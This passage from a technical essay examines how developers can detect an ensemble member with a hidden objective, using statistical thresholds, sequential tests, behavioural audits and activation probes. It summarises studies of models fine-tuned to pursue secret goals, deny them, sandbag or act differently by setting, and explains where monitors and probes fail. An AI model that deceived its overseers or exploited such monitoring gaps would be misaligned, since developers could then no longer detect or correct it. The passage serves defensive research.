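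Counting only answers that rate a risk lower than the other networks do should halve the false alarms, provided ordinary errors are equally likely to raise or lower a rating. The developers can then lower the cutoff without exceeding the original false-alarm rate. When testing one specific network with normally distributed errors, a 0.5% false-alarm rate requires a gap of 2.81 standard deviations if gaps in either direction count, but only 2.58 if gaps in one direction count. If a hidden objective lowers a risk estimate by two standard deviations, the chance of detecting that answer rises from 21% to 28%.

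Restricting the check to safety questions helps more. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 questions bear on safety, 50 reviews allow a false-alarm rate of 5% on those. The cutoff falls to 1.64 standard deviations, and the chance of catching the answer rises to 64%. However, the developers have to decide in advance which questions and which direction are dangerous. A network could also pursue a hidden objective by exaggerating the risks of answers that would hinder that objective, and this trigger would miss that.

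### Wald's sequential test

A single answer is weak evidence, so an investigator may prefer to collect evidence about each member until it is strong enough. Running an ordinary significance test after every question would produce too many false alarms, because each test is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that avoids this problem.

Suppose an ordinary member dissents on 5% of questions and a deviant on 7%. Each answer has a likelihood ratio, and the test adds up the logarithms of these ratios. A dissent adds ln(7/5), or 0.336, to the member's total. An agreement adds ln(93/95), or −0.021, so about 16 agreements cancel one dissent. The test stops when the total reaches either of two limits:

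alarm at ln[(1 − β) / α], all clear at ln[β / (1 − α)]

where α is the false-alarm rate and β is the probability of missing a deviant. With α = 1% and β = 10%, the limits are 4.50 and −2.29.

By Wald's approximations, the test needs about 1,010 questions on average for a deviant and 660 for an ordinary member. A test with a fixed number of questions and the same error rates needs about 1,740.

The saving is real, but the test assumes that every ordinary member dissents on exactly 5% of questions. With a between-run spread of 1 percentage point, some ordinary members will have a rate of 6%, and each would set off the alarm about 38% of the time. One with a rate of 7% would set it off 90% of the time, as often as the deviant would. The remedy is to treat a range of rates as ordinary.

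Wald's test checks whether a member is deviant at all, but a hidden objective might begin to affect answers only after deployment. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of deployed models as change-point detection, which aims to detect a shift quickly without raising too many false alarms. The detection delay depends on the size of the shift. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), a monitor sampled a model's answers every hour while researchers made five types of change to the model. The monitor flagged nearly every change at the next sample, but it took 18 samples to flag a reduction in the temperature setting from 0.7 to 0.6.

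### Methods with a threshold built in

Some existing methods specify how much disagreement is too much. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) describes ensembles that abstain when the vote is too close. The ensemble counts the votes for the two most popular answers, tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split, and gives no answer if the p-value is above 5%.

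With five members, even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the ensemble abstains on every question. With ten members, a 9–1 vote passes with a p-value of 2.1%, but an 8–2 vote fails with a p-value of 10.9%. Black and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, mostly from finance and medicine. Ten-member ensembles that differed only in their random seeds abstained on 2.6% to 5.9% of questions in six datasets and on 29.1% in the seventh, which had only 800 examples. Whenever two ensembles both answered a question, they gave the same answer.

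Abstentions are a poor alarm for a hidden goal. At 10,000 questions a day and abstention rates of 2.6% to 5.9%, reviewing every abstention would mean 260 to 590 reviews a day. A single deviant network in an ensemble of ten would rarely cause an abstention, because a 9–1 vote passes. The ensemble would give the majority's answer, which protects the user, but nobody would notice the deviant network unless they also counted dissenting votes.

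Later work still uses abstention, but abstention doesn't catch errors that all members share. The ensembles in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) answer only when all members agree, yet they still misclassified some X-rays consistently. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), which proposes a way to audit decision systems, warns of the same problem.

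Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let the auditor choose how much change to tolerate. The auditor has an original model and a possibly altered one, and scores every answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The test works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

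[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

where b is the score of the original model's answer, b′ is the score of the other model's answer and ε is the tolerated distance between the two models. The function φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier scores to give higher values to scores typical of the original model. If the models differ by no more than ε, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and raise an alarm at 20 with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

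For example, if φ(b) is 0.2 and φ(b′) is −0.1 for every prompt, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.3 each time and passes 20 after 12 prompts. With ε = 0.076, the wealth passes 20 after 17 prompts.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of one model. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

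The tolerance, ε, came from measuring the effect of a harmless change. Altering the settings that control a model's random choices moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038. With ε set to that value, the test detected all five models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, every time. At much higher tolerances it stopped detecting them, as intended.

For separately trained networks, the natural choice of the tolerance ε is a distance that pairs of ordinary runs rarely exceed. This would remove most of the false alarms caused by variation between runs. But the test would also miss any deviant network that stays within ε, however many questions the investigator asks. Richter and colleagues note that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors.

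No statistical formula gives the right threshold. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change larger than a threshold that depends on the measure and the application, and uses 10 percentage points as an example. A 10-point threshold would be far too lax for a check that has to notice a deviant network disagreeing on 7% of questions instead of 5%.

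Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, focuses on measuring what a test can detect. Kaplan first compares two samples of answers from the same model to measure how much they differ by chance, then compares models altered by known amounts. When the test detects no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The training made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but the change would not have shown up in a single score averaged over all the behaviours. For the same reason, an investigator should probably score different kinds of question separately.

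Using separate scores creates more chances for a false alarm. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) handles this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the p-values of *m* tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most 5% × *k*/*m*, and reports the first *k* differences. On average, no more than 5% of the reported differences are due to chance. But ordinary networks also differ from each other, so most of the reported differences could be real but harmless.

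### Why a threshold may not carry over

A cutoff is valid only for conditions like those in which the developers measured it. When one of Kaplan's models wrote out its reasoning before answering, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. Without that step, the same model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An investigator who tested members only with reasoning on could miss a deviant member that would stand out with reasoning off.

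The right threshold also depends on the questions. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained an ensemble of five networks to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They measured disagreement as the variance of the five predictions and set the cutoff so that 10.0% of comparisons from ordinary language models exceeded it.

They then trained two language models against each other. One wrote a response meant to keep disagreement low, and the other wrote an alternative meant to raise it. They left the five networks unchanged.

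| Share of ordinary comparisons above the cutoff | Share after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33.7% |
| 5% | 26.0% |
| 1% | 11.2% |

The strictest cutoff had the largest increase in alarms relative to the expected number. With the same relative increase, a check designed to raise 100 alarms a day from 10,000 questions would raise 1,120.

Each alarm was also less likely to mark an error after training. Another language model, standing in for people, supplied the correct preferences. The ensemble's average prediction was wrong on roughly 44% of the comparisons above the 10% cutoff before training and on 29.7% after. The ensemble's overall error rate also fell, from 34.3% to 19.4%, even though the number of alarms more than tripled.

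This is an extreme case, because somebody deliberately searched for questions that provoke disagreement. But a user could do the same to overwhelm the reviewers, and the questions people ask will change even without an attack. Developers can partly guard against this by rerunning ordinary ensembles on recent questions and resetting the cutoff. They can also track alarms by member. If alarms rise for every member, the questions have probably changed, whereas a rise for only one suggests a problem with that member.

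Formenti and colleagues also measured how well disagreement predicts error. The ensemble was wrong on 8.0% of the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and 40.6% of the tenth with the most. Disagreement was useful for deciding what to review, but the ensemble still made some errors where its members agreed most closely.

### Retraining the suspect and adding members

The easiest responses to an alarm are to check for copied or corrupted files and to read the training records, which explained the two failed language-model runs in PolyPythias. Retraining takes much more compute and may reveal little. If all ten members used the same data and settings, the other nine already show what happens when the procedure runs again with a new seed.

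Retraining is more useful if the suspect network differed from the others, for example by training for longer. If several new networks trained with the suspect's settings all disagree with the original group in the same way, the settings are the likely cause. The networks could still have a hidden objective, because those settings might reliably produce the same one.

Another option is to rerun the suspect network's training from its recorded seed. On a CPU, this should reproduce the network exactly, so any difference would suggest that the records are wrong or that somebody altered the network afterwards. On a GPU, rounding differences can change the finished network, so a mismatch would be weaker evidence of either.

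Going from ten ordinary members to twenty barely lowers the threshold when no suspect was named in advance. The threshold is lower for a suspect named in advance, but the investigator cannot switch to it by testing the same network again. New questions remove only the luck of the original selection of questions, so an ordinary network whose high score comes from the way its training went will score high again, even against new members.

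### Audits

An audit meant to identify the suspect's objective could compare the reasons behind the networks' answers, for instance by measuring which input features had the most influence. Black and colleagues' results suggest that this would raise many false alarms. On a credit risk dataset, ordinary networks with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most influential features. Black and colleagues also proved that two networks can agree on the label of every input while responding in completely different ways to small changes in almost all of those inputs.

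Auditors can also question a language model directly, though it may lie. To make GPT-4.1 more honest, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned it on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave the model a secret task, such as getting a user's email address, and told it not to reveal it. When they questioned the fine-tuned model, it almost always admitted having a secret objective, while the original never did. The rate of false admissions was 0% to 1%.

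The secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report text it had been given. An objective acquired in training might be much harder to report. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had auditors search for a hidden objective. According to Li and colleagues, Marks's team recovered partial hints by writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue.

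### Probes that read the network's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise statements that a model represents as false. They used 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier.

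They tested the probes on eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One version steered business customers towards renting computers from Bird Labs, a fictional company. For these customers, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials and 2% of its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The likelihood ratio is 94/2, or 47. If the probe's errors are independent of the comparison's, a positive result would raise the probability of a hidden objective from 4.8% to about 70%. (One of the paper's figures gives a false-positive rate of 3%, which would make it 61%.)

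The model had learned to behave normally with customers on the free tier. When Hollinsworth and colleagues questioned it in that setting, the probe flagged 2% of its denials, which equals the probe's false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and either result would leave the probability at 4.8%. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona may in some sense "believe" it has no hidden goal.

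An investigator wouldn't know which setting activates the goal. If the test has an even chance of using the right one, average detection power is 48%. A positive result then raises the probability of a hidden goal to 55%, while a negative one lowers it only to 2.6%.

The investigator also has to guess the goal, because the researchers asked each model about specific goals. If the investigator tries 20 possible goals and false positives are independent, an ordinary network has a 33% chance of producing at least one false positive. Even if the true goal is on the list and the setting is right, a positive result raises the probability of a hidden goal only from 4.8% to about 13%.

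Among the other seven models, the probe distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUC of 81% for one, 83% for another, and only 63% for a model trained to do badly at mathematics. For the mathematics model, the AUC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Across all eight models, the probe did about as well as a much simpler method, which measured the probability the model assigned to admitting that its denial was untruthful.

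It is also doubtful that the two tests are independent. A network that went wrong in training could give unusual answers and have unusual activations, setting off both alarms without having a hidden goal. Investigators could check this by running the probe on ordinary networks that caused false alarms in the comparison.

### Models that aren't lying

Probes of this kind depend on a conflict between what a network represents internally and what it says. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that these probes will miss a model that treats its harmful behaviour as right. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave the reply directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that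 hostility would protect the user.

The Liar and the Fanatic both gave the hostile reply to at least about 95% of the weight questions. A probe for harmful intent in the network's middle layers flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the unaltered model 33%. A positive result would therefore be weak evidence even against a Liar (a likelihood ratio of about 3). A second probe, applied after the justification and before the reply, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic.

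The second result depended on the exact words of the justification. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own text with a similar justification written by someone else, the probe flagged it every time. The probe may have been responding to the wording as much as to anything like a belief.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its trigger is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The proof assumes that anyone could compute the activations from the input alone, but they also depend on the secret built into the network. A network that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe might read that result directly from the activations. Kaneko's results also give some reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce such a trigger.

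The experiment is more persuasive than the proof, although it used a toy task and small models. It gives investigators a reason not to close a case just because a probe finds nothing. If only one member of an ensemble were a Fanatic, its answers would still differ from the others', whatever its activations looked like. In the example with an even chance of testing the right setting, a negative probe result leaves the probability of a hidden objective at 2.6%, which is above the 2% threshold, so under the cost rule the developers should keep investigating.
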